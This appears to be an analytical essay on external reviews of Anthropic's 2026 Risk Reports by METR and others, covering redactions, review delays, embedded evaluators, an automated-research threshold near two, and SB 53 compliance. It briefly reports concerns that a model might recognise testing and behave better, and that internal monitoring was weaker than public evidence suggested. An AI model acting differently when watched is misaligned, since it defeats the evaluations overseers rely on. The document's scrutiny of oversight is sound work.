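| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | 67 | Low, as a best guess | Methods might not detect a higher risk |
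| 5 November | Automated research, August report | 83 | Low | Models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

In March, METR (2026) worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

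The May review was harsher. Anthropic had based its conclusion about automated research partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer is 5% of the result. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

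In both reviews, therefore, some of the reassurance came from what happened after launch. This is good evidence about a model already in use, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it won't exist when Anthropic decides whether to release the next one.

METR handled revisions well. Anthropic changed both February reports in response to comments, so METR published separate reviews of the original and revised version of each, and told readers to rely on its reviews of the originals. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses the company fixed only after a reviewer had pointed them out. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted text for the March review, including five passages that the public could not see, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. California's law doesn't require the office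 that receives its summaries to do this kind of reading.

By October, the arguments for low risk had become less reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capabilities are the least durable of these reasons, because every new model weakens the argument. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

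The terms of that review were unfavourable to METR, because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved some of the methodology, but changed no conclusions. They described their work as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on the internal version of the report. The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers would not normally learn of a review that the company had blocked.

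The reviews also arrived late. The policy calls for comments within 30 days of receipt when external review is required. These reviews were voluntary, and only the March one appeared within 30 days of the report. If Anthropic moved to a three-month cycle, a review that took 83 days would leave it about a week to respond before the next report. Banks had a similar problem with their living wills.

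### A threshold near two

The November dispute concerned how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Anthropic's policy treats the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has reached, or will reach, double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

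Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as how many chips the company has.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on METR's findings, says the version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested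 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If Brinsa's account is right, the public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded much more certain than Anthropic was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

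METR's own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment that METR published alongside the review. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty.

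Those figures do not show whether the true number was above or below two. Yet the policy requires external review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the redactions are extensive. The company therefore still has something to lose by reaching that conclusion, though much less than under the old policy, and in practice METR was already reviewing the reports.

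According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

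Anthropic's reason is plausible, especially for this subject, because the details that would best show how AI speeds up research are also the ones a competitor would most like to copy. Outsiders will probably always depend heavily on a trusted reader to assess this danger, so it matters a good deal who that reader is and what the company can stop them from examining.

Bot Mutiny gives some details of METR's work at Anthropic. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and conducted around 15 interviews. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached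 any conclusion. That check could have provided unusually concrete evidence of how much attention the company gives to safety.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, while METR's staff were still doing that work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

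OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company can check things that a reviewer who receives only a finished report can't. For example, the evaluator could apply the bank regulators' use test to a recent decision. An evaluator who knew about the contractors' platforms might have asked in February why they weren't in the report. Reviews could also appear sooner after each report, since the reviewers would already understand the company.

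The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. Examiners can legally demand documents, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and it has acknowledged that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access to developers. Even with their legal powers, the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank took too long to act.

There are also few suitable evaluators. METR now works inside both companies, and it developed the original idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023, so it is partly judging a system it helped invent. Karnofsky has pointed out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. The policy bars reviewing organisations and individual reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but this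 rule does not mention donations from Anthropic employees.

### Separate documents for California

Anthropic handles compliance with California's SB 53 separately from its Risk Reports. In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, it defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and says it deals with the state's definition in "separate compliance frameworks". The separation is public, since Anthropic lists the policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework together on a public page.

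There are sensible reasons to keep the two documents separate. California's definition covers much smaller disasters and includes some cyberattacks, whereas the policy's four dangers don't include cyberattacks as a category of their own. A single document serving both purposes would be longer and more confusing. Separation may also allow the voluntary report to be more candid. Breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a penalty under SB 53, so lawyers will want every promise there to be modest. In a voluntary report, the company can describe more ambitious safeguards and admit when it fell short. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports this division.

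The same arrangement could also be an example of decoupling. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who also criticized OpenAI's investigation, that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its policy with a weaker compliance framework. Calvin objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is the subject of California's quarterly summaries. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

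If Calvin is right, the law's penalties apply to the document that commits Anthropic to the least, and the commitments that matter most for internal use remain voluntary. Anthropic could then probably stop publishing Risk Reports without violating its legal framework, although it would have to change its public policy and record the change. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to any reports it published.

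California's Office of Emergency Services could tell which description fits by comparing any summary that Anthropic filed for the summer of 2026 with the 186-page report the company published that August. If the summary covers the same models and incidents under the state's definitions, the two documents divide the work reasonably. If it contains less about internal use than the public report does, Anthropic's compliance work has become separate from its risk analysis.
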